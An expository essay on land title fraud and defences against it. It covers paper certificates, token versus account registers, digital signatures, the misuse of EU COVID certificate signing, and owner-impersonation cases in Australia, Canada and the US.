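The New South Wales Law Reform Commission gives the example of a thief who steals a genuine certificate from a house, forges the owner's signature on a transfer and sells the land to an honest buyer. Once the registrar records the buyer as owner, the old owner loses it.

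Fraudsters could also copy a certificate instead of stealing it. In 2009 the Australian law firm Swaab passed on a warning from the New South Wales land office about a group in Victoria that was using counterfeit certificates and forged identity papers to borrow against other people's property. The land office had added an authentication code to its certificates in January 2004, so the counterfeiters copied the earlier format, which had no security features. Honest owners still held certificates in that format, so a lender could not reject one just because it had no code.

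The counterfeits could be accurate in every detail. A fake certificate for Ruth's house would correctly name Ruth as the owner, and a lender who checked it against the register would find that the two matched. The deception was in using the certificate to suggest that the person holding it was Ruth.

Swaab also listed replacement certificates among the frauds then increasing. An impostor would tell the land office that the certificate was lost and get a new one, often for an unmortgaged property, where no lender held the original. No examiner could have detected this from the paper, because the land office had printed it. The firm could only suggest checking the register for a note that the office had issued a replacement, and then asking the seller or borrower more questions.

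New South Wales canceled every certificate of title on 11 October 2021, when fewer than half of the state's properties still had a paper one. Owners no longer have to produce a certificate to register a sale, according to NSW Land Registry Services' *When did NSW LRS stop issuing Certificates of title?* (2024), and a search of the register shows who owns a property.

Queensland had acted earlier, ending the legal effect of certificates on 1 October 2019, according to the Queensland Government. Certificates had been optional since 1994, and by 2019 only about 11% of titles still had one, according to Bell Legal's *Real property changes*. The law also stopped people from creating a mortgage by leaving a certificate with a lender, according to HopgoodGanim's *Paper certificates of title redundant*. Electronic conveyancing became compulsory on 20 February 2023, and some accounts, including Elzer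 (2023) in *Risk of fraud minimised in property transactions*, wrongly date the end of Queensland's certificates to that month.

Abolishing paper certificates removed the risks of their loss, theft and counterfeiting, as Titles Queensland says, but it also removed an obstacle to fraud. To sell Ruth's house, a fraudster had to steal her certificate, copy it or persuade the land office to issue a replacement, and any of these could fail. Without certificates, the fraudster can skip that step, and more depends on how well somebody checks that the seller is the registered owner.

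### Checking an object or checking a person

Economists draw a similar distinction between kinds of money. *Token- or Account-Based* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compares paying for a coffee in cash with sending money over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. The café only has to decide whether the banknote is genuine and can ignore who the customer is. Fedwire has no object to inspect, so the Federal Reserve has to check that the bank whose account will be reduced authorized the instruction.

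The post credits the idea to the economists Charles Kahn and William Roberds, who surveyed the field together in *Why pay?* (2009). Kahn had already set out the distinction in a talk, also called *Why Pay?* (2006): systems that pass an object around depend on protection against counterfeits, and account systems depend on verifying identity. Identity theft, in other words, is the account system's version of counterfeiting, as Kahn, Rivadeneyra and Wong (2018) point out in *Should the Central Bank Issue E-money?*

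In 2016, hackers reportedly got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment instructions in its name to the New York Fed, which paid out $81 million. They stole from an account without counterfeiting any money. Liberty Street Economics cites a US Treasury report that put all the counterfeit dollars in circulation at about $70 million, with an upper limit of $200 million, so this one theft probably exceeded the value of all the fake notes then in use.

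An entry in a title register is like an account. The registrar holds the record and changes it when the owner gives an instruction. The paper certificate was a mixture of account and banknote, because whoever presented it had to pass as the owner it named. The 2009 fraudsters therefore needed forged identity papers as well as a forged certificate. Once the certificate has gone, only the forged identity papers are useful. A fraudster then tries to gain the power to change the record by posing as Ruth or as a conveyancer acting for her, hacking the register, or bribing an official.

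Every attempt to change the register has to go through one office, which has the owner's name and can ask the owner before it acts. This helps the owner, who may never hear of a convincing forged deed or certificate that is shown privately to buyers and lenders. The disadvantage is that a forgery that fools the registrar takes effect, whereas a forged banknote remains worthless even after someone accepts it.

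Economists disagree about how clear the distinction between tokens and accounts is. According to a Liberty Street Economics post, Bitcoin fits both definitions. Its owners spend it with a secret key, which works like proof of identity for an account, but the network also verifies the coin itself by tracing its history and checking that nobody has already spent it. The post suggests that economists should perhaps drop the two terms. Two months later, Kahn (2020) answered in *Tokens vs. Accounts* that the distinction is still useful in real payments, even if computer scientists find it irrelevant.

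Land records have the same kind of overlap. A title search in Richmond traces a house's history to check for an earlier sale to somebody else, much as the Bitcoin network does with a coin. So not every land system fits into one category or the other. But we can still say what a fraudster would have to fake in each place. In Richmond it might be an old deed or a seller's identity, and in Leeds it is mainly the identity or authority of whoever requests a change to the register.

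### What a register leaves undecided

A county recorder's files can help decide which of two valid deeds to the same land takes priority, but they are only evidence of whether either deed is valid, so they don't settle who owns the land. If a seller signs two genuine deeds to the same house, for example, the buyer who files first may win because of the filing. Calling a record authoritative is therefore of little use without saying which fact it decides.

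Title registers have similar limits. Carruthers lists several rights that can bind a buyer in Australia even though they are not on the register. A tenant living in the house under an unregistered lease may be able to stay. A neighbor may have an unregistered right of way, or may have gained a strip of land by occupying it for long enough. The original South Australian system also made an exception for wrongly described boundaries, so the register was less conclusive about a plot's boundaries than about its ownership.

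Other statutes add more rights of this kind, and the New South Wales Law Reform Commission considered them perhaps the most damaging departure from the mirror principle. It found that no Torrens jurisdiction had fully achieved that principle, and that buyers got no compensation for losses caused by rights they could not have found on the register. Buyers had to check separately with other public bodies.

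Forged papers can still do harm in these gaps. If Daniel finds someone living in the house who produces a ten-year lease, the register may not show whether the lease is real, so he again has to examine a document and ask Ruth about it. His visit at least gives him a reason to ask, because a tenant who claims to be in occupation has to be there.

The English register is also somewhat less decisive than the Australian ones. Carruthers found in 2015 that English courts were increasingly falling back on ordinary property law when an invalid transfer had been registered, though one recent appeal had gone the other way. The registered buyer is still the legal owner in the meantime, but an English court is more likely than an Australian one to reverse the result.

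Ownership of land that has never been registered still depends on the deeds, because there is no entry to consult. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) counts more than 27 million titles covering more than 90% of the land area of England and Wales. If a search finds no title for a field, the field may still have an owner. The buyer then needs someone who can read old deeds, and a fraudster can still gain from forging one well.

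The forger could also try to get the field registered. About 100,000 first registrations went through in 2025–26, and if an application based on forged deeds succeeded, later buyers could rely on the resulting title. A title registry is therefore most like an American title searcher when it brings land into the system. South Australia's Parliament seems to have seen the danger of forged deeds. Its *Real Property Act* of 1858 let the commissioners refuse an application if the evidence of title was imperfect, or advertise it as far away as London and allow up to three years for objections.

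## Documents digitally signed by their issuer

A document digitally signed by its issuer is a file with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature gives readers something better to check than ink and handwriting, which are all an official has to judge in old deeds when land is first registered. The design falls between paper and register. Holders keep the document and show it to whoever asks, as landowners once did with certificates of title, but readers check it with a number the issuer has published and can ignore how it looks.

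### The arithmetic of a signature

The issuer first generates two related numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Suppose HM Land Registry wanted to sign a certificate stating that Ruth owns her house in Leeds. Its software would turn the text into a hash, a number of fixed length that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even a comma. It would then use the private key to calculate a second number from the hash, and attach this number to the file as the signature.

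RSA, a widely used method, does this with remainders. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of Ruth's certificate is 4. To sign, the registry raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A buyer's software computes the hash from the certificate, cubes the signature to get 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the certificate passes.

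If a forger replaces Ruth's name with his own, the hash of the new text is 5. The old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The forger needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and 14 works. With numbers this small, he could find it by trial and error, or notice that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use a number of 600 digits or more in place of 33, and nobody has published a practical way to split a well-chosen one into its factors.

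A better image generator doesn't help a forger get past these checks. The software ignores the certificate's appearance, so even a realistic fake fails if its number is wrong. A mathematical breakthrough or a large quantum computer might help the forger, and issuers would then have to change their signing method and sign all their documents again.

A forger can more easily deceive the reader about the key. He can generate a pair of keys, sign a false certificate correctly, and claim that the public key belongs to the land registry. A buyer who gets the key from a link in the seller's email will see a successful check. The forger can also send a fake screenshot of a successful check, which image generators are good at producing. So buyers have to run the check themselves, with a key from a source the seller doesn't control. The EU organized this centrally for its COVID certificates. The European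 Commission (2021) published rules that established a chain of trust from each country's health authorities to the individual issuers, and it built a central system to connect the countries.

### Monday's certificate and Tuesday's sale

Suppose the registry gives Ruth a signed certificate of ownership for her house on Monday. On Tuesday she sells the house to Daniel, and the registrar records him as the owner. On Wednesday she tries to sell it again by sending the certificate to another buyer, Priya. Priya's software confirms the signature because the registry issued the certificate and nobody has altered it.

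The registry could make certificates expire after 24 hours, so Ruth would need a new one for Priya, which the registry would refuse to issue. Or it could publish a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of certificates that people should no longer accept. Staff would add Monday's certificate when they entered Daniel's name, and Priya's software would find it there on Wednesday. But the software can only detect revocations included in its latest copy of the list. If the registry publishes the list at midnight and Ruth meets Priya on Tuesday evening, the software will still accept the certificate.

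An online status check closes that gap. Priya's software sends the certificate's serial number to the registry, which replies that the certificate is good or revoked. The registry must know who owns the house now to reply correctly, so Priya has in effect consulted the register. She could have searched for the house directly, because the register for England and Wales has been open to the public since 1990. When a fact can change overnight, a signed certificate that needs a fresh status check therefore provides little more than a reference number.

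Real sales take longer than this one. Registration comes last, after the buyer has paid the purchase tax. HM Land Registry processes nearly half of applications within a week, but others take months. Until the Registry records Daniel as the owner, the register still names Ruth, and a status check on Monday's certificate would return "good". To guard against this, Daniel's conveyancer makes an official search before Daniel pays. The search gives Daniel's application priority over later ones if it arrives within thirty working days. Only a central record can offer that protection, because Priya's conveyancer will check the same record and find Daniel's search.

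Signed documents are better suited to facts that don't change, such as a date of birth or the award of a degree. Unlike a register, they can also be checked without a connection to the issuer.

### Who is holding the document

Anyone can copy a signed file, and every copy passes the check. If Ruth emails her certificate to an estate agent and a thief gets into the agent's mailbox, the thief has a copy that passes just as hers does.

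Mobile driving licenses and digital identity wallets protect against copying with a pair of keys generated on the holder's phone. The private key never leaves the phone, and the issuer includes the public key in the data it signs. When someone checks the license, their device sends the phone a random number, which the phone signs with its private key. A thief who copies the file to another phone can't produce that signature. The issuer also signs the portrait, so an impostor can't replace the holder's face with his own, as OnlyFake's customers could on a picture of a card.

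Some American states already issue digitally signed driver's licenses, and EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. These would make a notary's job easier, but the notary would still have to compare the signed portrait with the person in the room. On a video call, face-swapping software could defeat that comparison.

### Valid certificates for Mickey Mouse

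During the pandemic, European countries used issuer signatures in the EU Digital COVID Certificate, a QR code, on a phone or on paper, that recorded a vaccination, a test or a recovery. A Commission report published by the Council of the EU explains that issuers such as hospitals and laboratories put the data into the code and signed it with their own private keys. They had issued more than 1.7 billion certificates by the end of February 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022).

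In October 2021 people began circulating Covid pass codes in the names of Adolf Hitler, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, and official apps briefly accepted them. The Irish Times' *Covid pass for double-jabbed ‘Adolf Hitler’ subject of Dutch inquiry* reports that someone on a hacker forum was selling working codes in any name for €300. Because EU member states recognized each other's certificates, a code that worked in one country worked in all 27.

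*The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, gives two plausible explanations for the bogus vaccine passports that carried official signatures. Someone might have stolen a private key, which would let them sign any number of certificates with any date. The authorities would then have to withdraw the key, invalidating every genuine certificate it had signed. Or someone might have got into a system that issues certificates and made it sign false data. The authorities could then shut that person out and, if they had kept good records, cancel only the false certificates. The evidence was ambiguous because the bogus codes were signed with several countries' keys, mostly Macedonia's but also France's and Poland's.

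The Commission concluded that nobody had stolen the keys. It blamed "persons with valid credentials to access the national IT systems", or somebody misusing those credentials, according to Vumetric's *EU key management in 2022* (2021). With a login, the fraudsters could get valid signatures on certificates containing false information, without breaking the cryptography or imitating a certificate's appearance.

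As far as Educated Guesswork could tell, the EU system had no way to cancel individual certificates. Several countries built their own lists, but the Commission did not adopt an EU-wide mechanism, under which a certificate revoked in one country would show as invalid in the others, until 21 March 2022, about five months after the Hitler code appeared. The Commission described the number of fraudulent or mistaken certificates as very low, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Digital COVID Certificate*. A certificate in Mickey Mouse's name was easy to spot, but a false one for a real person who had skipped the vaccine would have looked like any other.

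An online status check would have created a privacy problem, because the server would learn where people were whenever an app asked about their certificates. Educated Guesswork considers sending every scanner a list of the hashes of all valid certificates. At 16 bytes per hash, the list for Poland's nearly 40 million people would take up about 640 megabytes. Alternatively, the app could send only the first ten bits of a certificate's hash and receive all the valid hashes that begin the same way. For Poland that would be about 39,000 hashes, or roughly 600 kilobytes, and the server wouldn't know which of the 39,000 people's certificates was being checked. A public land register has less need for such measures.

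According to the blog, some fraud in vaccine passes could be tolerated because vaccination doesn't give perfect immunity. Fraud in land records is more serious, since a single false certificate could cost a buyer the price of a house.

### Signing a transfer without a witness

HM Land Registry uses this technology for the transfer that Ruth signs when she sells. On 1 August 2025 it invited conveyancers to send in documents with qualified electronic signatures, a legally defined type (HM Land Registry, 2025). According to *Practice guide 82* (HM Land Registry, 2025), such a signature must identify the signer, make any later change to the document detectable, and rest on a certificate from a qualified trust service provider, usually a private company. The provider is therefore the issuer here, and it vouches that a particular signing key belongs to Ruth.

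HM Land Registry's *Notice 2 (under rule 54C of the Land Registration Rules 2003)* (2025) set the terms of a pilot in which one conveyancer uploads the agreed transfer to a signing platform and lists the people who must sign. The platform emails each signer a link and sends them to a provider, which verifies their identity and issues a certificate. A signer who already has a certificate can use it with a PIN, a one-time password or both. After everyone else has signed and the sale completes, the conveyancer adds the date and time and signs last. Whoever applies for registration must first check that all the signatures are valid. The file must also contain timestamps and long-term validation data, so that people can still verify the signatures after the certificates have expired.

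The identity check includes biometric tests such as facial recognition, which HM Land Registry compares to passport verification. The law treats the electronic document as equivalent to a deed, although it isn't one, so it doesn't need a witness. An ordinary electronic signature on a transfer still needs a witness who is physically present and a code sent to the signer's phone.

Removing the witness probably weakens identity checking only slightly. A witness to a paper deed watches somebody sign but doesn't have to establish who that person is, and a forger can invent a witness as easily as a signature. However, a witness may notice a relative pressing Ruth to sign, which a provider's face check is unlikely to detect.

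A qualified signature prevents several older kinds of forgery. A forger can't trace Ruth's signature or paste it from a scan, and a dishonest party can't change the price or swap a page after she has signed. A relative with access to her papers would also have to pass a face check.

An impostor who passes the provider's identity check gets a real certificate in Ruth's name. His signature on the transfer is then valid, and the conveyancer who checks it before applying to the registry will find nothing wrong. If he can reuse the certificate, passing one check might let him sign both a sale and a mortgage. Ruth may not know, because the platform can offer several providers and she may never have dealt with the one he used. If she finds out, the provider can revoke the certificate, but that won't reverse a transfer the registrar has already entered.

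In February 2026 Nationwide, Britain's biggest building society, became the first lender to accept qualified signatures on mortgage deeds. The firm Your Conveyancer used the first one for a remortgage. In Nationwide's announcement (2026), a director of Veyco, which supplies the signing technology, claimed too much when he said it was "eradicating fraud, risk, and uncertainty for lenders".

Few others have followed. The registry had received one document signed this way by the end of 2025 and five by the end of March 2026, from only two businesses. The consultancy Novus Strategy got these figures through a freedom of information request, according to *Slow take-up of QES at HMLR with just five submissions in Q1* in Today's Conveyancer. *Digital signatures uptake stalls in conveyancing sector* (Loc, 2026) reports that in July the registry expected more than 300 transactions with qualified signatures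 by the end of August. That is about a sixtieth of the more than 18,000 requests it receives each day to update the register or create a new title.

Signing platforms, providers and lawyers blame the registry's rules in an open letter that Loc describes. Everyone who signs a document must use a qualified signature, so one person who prefers ink prevents the others from using one. The parties must also sign the same file, whereas English buyers and sellers usually sign separate copies. HM Land Registry's *Qualified Electronic Signatures* (2025) argues that the 2002 Act refers to "a document" and that nobody can add ink to a locked electronic file. A lawyer at the firm Fladgate disputed that reading in a comment on the post, and the registry replied that its own barrister agreed with it. Mortgage Solutions' *Land Registry e-signatures used just five times in Q1* (2026) reports that Novus Strategy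 puts more of the blame on firms' systems and a shortage of identity-checking services that work with the signatures.

The slow take-up matters more for fraud than any weakness in the signatures. As long as the registry accepts ink, a forger who wants to avoid the face check can send in a paper transfer with a traced signature and an invented witness. The registry has said it might allow interim options for a limited time. If it lets one party sign on paper, requiring a qualified signature from the seller would keep most of the protection, since the impostor usually poses as the seller, while requiring one only from the buyer would protect almost nobody.

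## Proving that the applicant is the owner

Because the register determines who owns Ruth's house in Leeds, a thief who wants to sell it has to get the registrar to replace her name with the buyer's. The usual method is owner impersonation, which means posing as the true owner to sell or mortgage a property. Someone therefore has to carry out identity verification, which means checking that the applicant is who they claim to be and is the owner named on the register. Often they just look at a passport. So people no longer have to judge deeds, but they still have to check a document, and Ruth can still lose her house if they accept a forged one.

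How serious this is depends on what the checker uses besides the passport. In the Australian and Canadian cases below, fraudsters with convincing documents deceived professionals who relied on documents. Several of the frauds failed when somebody contacted the real owner through a channel the fraudsters had not supplied.

### Which John Smith?

Suppose a man hands a conveyancer a passport in the name of John Smith and asks to sell a house registered to John Smith. The passport may be fake, or it may be genuine but belong to another man who looks like him. Even if the passport is genuine and his, he may not be the John Smith who owns the house.

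The English register gives an owner's name and contact address but no photograph or date of birth, so it can't prove that an applicant is the owner. Thomas, Low and Griggs (2012), in *Land Fraud and Inappropriate Dealings in an Electronic Environment*, compare this to a bank checking who owns an account. A driver's license may show that a customer is called John Smith, but the bank should still ask for proof that the John Smith account is his.

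ARNECC, the joint council of Australia's land registrars, writes model rules for electronic conveyancing. Its guidance *Right to Deal* (2024) tells conveyancers to look for documents that link the client to the property, such as a council rates notice, a utility bill, a land tax assessment or the existing mortgage. They should also check whether the client is old enough to have bought the house when the registered owner did, since a younger client may be the owner's child with the same name.

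The age test is good because it uses a fact from the register. The documents are much weaker evidence. Thomas and colleagues point out that a thief can intercept a rates notice in the post or fake one, and they call New Zealand's reliance on such documents "not credible". So a conveyancer may examine a passport carefully and then accept a gas bill as proof of ownership, which matters most.

Land offices once had a better way to confirm that an applicant was the owner, because they could rely on witnesses who knew the signer. New Zealand's law limited who could routinely witness a transfer to people such as solicitors, clergymen, justices of the peace and postmasters, and the registrar could ask whether the witness personally knew the signer. A postmaster who had known John Smith for twenty years could identify him and his house without any documents. This stopped working as people moved around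 more and bought land far from home.

Even the real owner may have no right to sell alone. Consumer Protection WA's *$21,200 penalty after Perth home sold without co-owner's consent* (2017) describes an agency that sold a house for a man who co-owned it with his wife. He had told the agency that the Taliban had killed her and their children, but she was alive and had not agreed to the sale. Checking his passport would not have revealed this, which is why ARNECC tells conveyancers to contact every co-owner.

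### Two houses in Perth

Roger Mildenhall lived in Cape Town and owned two houses in Perth, Western Australia. In 2010 fraudsters sold one of them, a rental property in the suburb of Karrinyup, for A$485,000. *Intensive joint investigation into real estate scams* (2010), from the state land office, Landgate, describes the fraud. The fraudsters appear to have intercepted his mail in South Africa, and they gave his estate agent in Perth new contact details for him. Then they asked for an urgent sale and promised the agent more business. They supplied forged documents, along with papers in which a notary in Nigeria vouched for the seller's identity. The money went to a bank account in China.

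The Canberra Times' *Nigerian scammers sell Perth man's home* reports that they also tried to sell his other house, which still held his furniture and two cars. A neighbor told him in time to stop it. (The newspaper dates the Karrinyup sale to June, while the state government dates it to August.)

The register accurately named Mildenhall as the owner throughout, and according to the papers, Mildenhall wanted to sell. The change of contact details greatly helped the thieves, because they would have received any question the agent sent to the new address.

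In September 2010 another Perth agent reported a bogus seller whose name did not match the one on the register. A single search exposed him. Checking the register reliably stops an impostor who gets the owner's name wrong, but the name is public, so a careful impostor will get it right.

In the second successful fraud, in April 2011, someone sold a house in Ballajura, another suburb of Perth, for A$410,000. The owners were living in Nigeria and found out in August, when they came back and wanted to inspect the house. According to Thomas and colleagues, nobody handling the sale in Perth had met the supposed owners. Real Estate Business' *House sold without owners' knowledge alleged* (2012) reports that the selling agent later faced a disciplinary case.

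### The letter from Pretoria

Western Australia changed its rules twice in response. In November 2011 it required estate agents and settlement agents, the state's conveyancers, to verify their clients' identities. Landgate then introduced its own standard for anyone selling or mortgaging land, which became compulsory on 2 January 2013. The person must produce original identity documents, and someone must compare the photographs with their face at a meeting. Landgate's chief executive admitted that this was unlikely to stop every determined fraudster.

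The current version, Landgate's *VOI-01 Western Australian Registrar and Commissioner of Titles Joint Practice* (2025), calls for two checks on sellers, one by the estate agent before the contract and one by the conveyancer before the money is transferred. Copies of documents, even certified ones, are unacceptable. If the seller is abroad, an Australian consular officer should do the check. The guide also states that "mere mechanical compliance" is not enough, and gives the example of a seller who looks younger or older than the registered owner.

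In October 2012, a much simpler precaution stopped an attempt to sell a Perth house fraudulently. Someone emailed a local agency in the name of the owners, who lived in South Africa, then phoned several times to ask it to sell the house. The agency followed the 2011 guidance and sent a confirmation of the new contact details to the original address on file. The owners replied that the request was bogus, according to WA ScamNet's *Real estate scam attempt thwarted* (2012). The agency didn't have to judge any document, but it was somewhat lucky, because the fraudsters had probably intercepted an earlier report to the owners and might have intercepted this message too.

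WA ScamNet's *Arrest in Nigeria over real estate fraud attempt in Australia* (2014) describes another group's attempt, three months later, to sell a house in Falcon, south of Perth. A man using a Yahoo address in the name of one of the owners, who lived in Johannesburg, got documents about the property from its managing agency. In January 2013 he asked the agency to sell the house. He returned a signed sales agreement with copies of two fake passports and a letter, supposedly from the Australian High Commission in Pretoria, confirming the owners' identities.

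The state had just made consular officers responsible for checking sellers abroad, so the fraudsters forged a consular letter confirming the check. The letter was no harder to fake than the passports, because it too came from the person whose identity was in doubt. A consular check adds protection only if the consulate sends the result directly or the agent confirms it by calling the consulate at a number found independently.

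Staff at the agency, who had attended a fraud seminar, became suspicious. They reported the case and kept up the correspondence for the police, who arranged a fake sale at A$785,000. In August 2014 Nigerian officers arrested a man who came to a courier's office to collect the papers, carrying a forged driver's license in the owner's name. A Lagos court sentenced him to a year in prison.

By then, police had counted two successful frauds of this kind in the state in five years, both before the new rules. That is encouraging, but two cases are too few to show that the rules prevented others.

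The attempts have continued. *Scammer targets $900k WA land sale in overseas fraud attempt* (Crotty, 2026) reports that ten settlement agents received identical emails in 2026 from someone who claimed to own a vacant block in Yanchep, north of Perth. The sender claimed to be overseas and wanted a name changed on the title and help selling the land for about A$900,000. The agents found the emails suspicious and the attempt failed.

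A fraudster can write to ten agents as easily as to one, and needs only one careless reply. If each agent independently recognized such an approach 95% of the time, the chance that all ten would recognize it is about 60%, leaving about a 40% chance that at least one would not. A system that lets any one of several hundred professionals vouch for a seller is therefore much easier to deceive than the average professional in it.

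### The impostor in the lawyer's office

British Columbia had two similar cases in 2021. LTSA, which runs the province's land title register, found that property managers had taken instructions from unfamiliar phone numbers and email addresses and handed over documents that helped the fraudsters pose as owners living abroad. Estate agents then accepted a scanned copy of a forged South African passport. In one case a legal professional also relied on a copy, and the transfer went through. *Fraud alert* (2021), from LIANS, the insurer of Nova Scotia's lawyers, passed on the warning that July.

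Meeting the client and handling the cards can guard against forged scans, but it failed to expose an impostor in Surrey, British Columbia, in July 2026. According to LIANS's *Real estate identity fraud* (2026), a company wanted to borrow C$950,000 from a private lender against a newly built duplex that was empty, for sale and had no mortgage. The company's lawyer met its sole director in person and copied a driver's license, a social insurance card, a social services card and a permanent resident card, all of which seemed to be in order.

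The lawyer still felt that something was wrong. She tried to contact the company's accountant and found that no accountant of that name existed. Then she drove past the accounting firm's address and found no office there. Finally, she called the estate agent advertising the duplex, who was in touch with the registered owner. When the owner came to her office, she saw that this was not the person she had met.

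The lawyer's first two checks showed that the borrower's story was false. The third found the real owner, so it no longer mattered how convincing the four cards were. The insurer for British Columbia's lawyers, which issued the alert, noted that nobody had checked the cards with authentication software, and recommended doing so even after meeting a client in person. The software might have exposed the fakes sooner, but if it had missed them, a lawyer who relied on it and made no phone calls would have been worse off than this one.

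It also helped that the duplex was on the market, because anyone could find the agent's number. For a vacant lot with no agent or tenant, the lawyer might have had nobody to contact except the owner, at whatever address the register held.

When a company owns the property, the lawyer must also know who is entitled to act for the company. In Ontario a fraudster may file a change of directors, then arrive with an invented minute book and ask for a loan, as a lawyers' insurer explained at LTSA's *2026 Industry Symposium* (2026). The province may accept such filings without inquiry, and in 2018 its Court of Appeal agreed that the law did not contemplate outsiders relying on them. Ontario's official company filings, like a Virginia clerk's deeds, only record what somebody submitted. In the Surrey case the company had not changed its directors recently, so checking the filings would not have raised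 suspicion.

### Notaries who were never there

In an American sale, the notary who certifies the seller's signature may not exist. The American Land Title Association, the title insurers' trade body, surveyed the industry in May 2024 and got 783 responses. ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud* (2024) reports how many companies considered each notarization problem at least "somewhat common" in attempted owner impersonation:

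| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The fraudster used false notary credentials | 43% |
| The fraudster used a real notary's credentials without consent | 31% |
| The fraudster fooled a notary in person with a false ID | 26% |
| The notary took part in the crime | 22% |
| The fraudster passed the checks for online notarization | 7% |

These figures count the respondents who reported each problem as common, and one company could name several problems. They don't measure what share of frauds used each method.

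Still, in the two most often named problems, no honest notary looked at anything, so better training in spotting fake licenses would not help. A title company can look up an unfamiliar notary on the state's list, which should expose an invented one. If the fraudster has used a real notary's name and number, the company has to call the notary to check. It could avoid both problems by choosing the notary itself. Of the companies that had encountered attempted fraud, 86% considered a seller who wanted to sign by mail with their own notary a common warning sign.

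The 7% for online notarization is harder to interpret. In an online session, the signer typically answers questions drawn from personal records while software checks the ID. Fraudsters may find these checks hard to pass, or may rarely try because stamping a deed with a false seal is easier. The survey is more than two years old, and tools for faking a face on video have improved since.

The questions about personal history are probably the weakest part. In the same survey, 53% of companies reported that fraudsters commonly had the real owner's birth date, 46% the driver's license number and 43% the Social Security number.

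### Asking the office that issued the card

Someone who doubts a driver's license can check it with the office that issued it, just as a lawyer who doubts an accountant can call the accounting firm. Ontario lets anyone check online whether a license number is valid. Australia's Document Verification Service goes further by comparing the name and other details on an identity document with the issuing agency's own record, according to Docusign's *Update for Australia and New Zealand*. Businesses must sign an agreement with the government before using the service, and approval takes two to three weeks, according to IDMatch, the government's site for the service.

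Checking an applicant's ID details against the issuer's record applies the register design to identity. A $15 picture of a license with an invented number fails this check, however realistic it looks.

Checking a license with its issuer can fail because the issuer may confirm only that such a license exists. If a fraudster puts his own portrait on a card with Ruth's real name, birth date and license number, every detail the issuer checks will match. The ALTA figures suggest that many fraudsters already have those details. The check therefore has to include the applicant's face, compared with either the portrait in the issuer's files or the digitally signed portrait in a passport's chip.

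New Zealand's 2026 identity code, for firms with duties to prevent money laundering, distinguishes whether a person's details are right from whether they belong to the person presenting them. Digital Identity NZ's *What the new AML/CFT Identity Verification Code means for digital identity* (2026) explains that a digital credential must reach a high level of "information assurance" for the first and of "binding assurance" for the second. The code also simplifies the use of the government's Confirmation Service, with which firms check a customer's details against official records. Mobile ID World's *UK Finalizes Trust Framework for Certified Digital Verification Services* reports that the British government has opened some of its data to certified digital identity companies.

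Verifying a person's identity doesn't show that they own the house. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 81* is unusual in requiring checks of both. Its digital standard requires biometric and cryptographic checks of the client's identity, and verification that the client owns the property or is otherwise a genuine party to the deal. A conveyancer who meets the standard reaches a "safe harbour", meaning that the registry treats the duty to verify identity as fulfilled. Methods of proving ownership were less developed when the guide came out, and Propertymark's *Homebuyers now able to use smartphones to prove identities* reported that the registry would explore better digital evidence linking a person to a particular property.

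The common checks compare as follows:

| Check | Is the document genuine? | Is the presenter its subject? | Is that person the registered owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the original card at a meeting | Often settles it | Usually | No |
| Asking the issuer about the name and number | Confirms only that the details are real | No | No |
| Reading the chip and comparing a live face | Yes | Usually | No |
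| Rates notice or utility bill | No | No | Weak evidence |
| Contacting the owner at details already on file | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Yes, if the owner answers |

### Where the first record came from

An issuer's record is only as reliable as the check the issuer made when creating it. A licensing office may have relied on a birth certificate, which has no photograph, so anyone of about the right age could present it. If an impostor obtained a license with Ruth's name and his own photograph, the look-up will confirm that the license is valid, and the face comparison will match him to it.

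The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) to its digital identity rules uses the term "commencement of identity" for the starting point of this regress. The term refers to the first official record of a person in the country, such as a birth registration or an immigration record.

Each proof of identity depends on an earlier one, and land offices see this problem most clearly with people who have no photographic identification. Western Australia lets an adult who has known such a person make a declaration of identity for them, but someone must first verify that adult's identity by the same procedure. The check then depends on a second person, who presumably has a passport. Landgate warns that the risk of a wrong identification is much higher in these cases.

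The regress can stop at a record made when nobody had a reason to lie. A chain that starts there is fairly safe if a fraudster who arrives later can't alter its early links. The purchase of a house is a good starting point because an impostor has little to gain from paying for a house and putting it in Ruth's name. The buyer is therefore very probably the real owner afterward. If the registry recorded something at the purchase that only Ruth could later reproduce, such as a key on her phone, it could recognize her when she came to sell.

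LTSA proposed something similar at its 2026 symposium, an account run by the registry that would link a verified person to the property they own. In 2012, Thomas and colleagues had mentioned a simpler version, a secret number for each title.

People who already own their homes are harder to protect, because they would have to open accounts years after buying and an impostor could open one first. The impostor could then keep passing as the owner, which is worse than a single forged passport. A registry could reduce this risk by writing to the address it already holds and waiting before activating the account. The first check would need to be stricter than the ones it replaces.

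Even a good login proves only that the same person has returned. *From Paper to Electronic* (Low, 2009) separates registration, when a system first establishes who somebody is, from authentication, when it recognizes them again. It compares how electronic land registries admitted the professionals who file documents. Ontario and New Zealand checked every user's identity before issuing a digital key. British Columbia used usernames and passwords, and checked the identity of one authorized person at each firm, who could then nominate colleagues for access without an identity check on each of them. At its 2026 symposium, LTSA proposed that professional regulators issue digital credentials to their members, which the registry would verify.

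### Professionals or direct applications

Most registries leave it to a lawyer or conveyancer to check that the applicant is the owner. The best argument for this is the case of the Surrey lawyer, who could see the whole transaction and noticed that it felt wrong. A professional can also refuse the work, and has a license and insurance to protect.

The professional who checks the seller is usually working for the seller, so a fraudster can choose who checks him. Established clients also get less scrutiny. In a Queensland case that Thomas and colleagues describe, a bank left mortgage papers for a husband to sign and never contacted his wife, who owned the property. He allegedly forged her signature on two mortgages. The solicitors who held her certificate of title had given it to him without asking her to sign for it.

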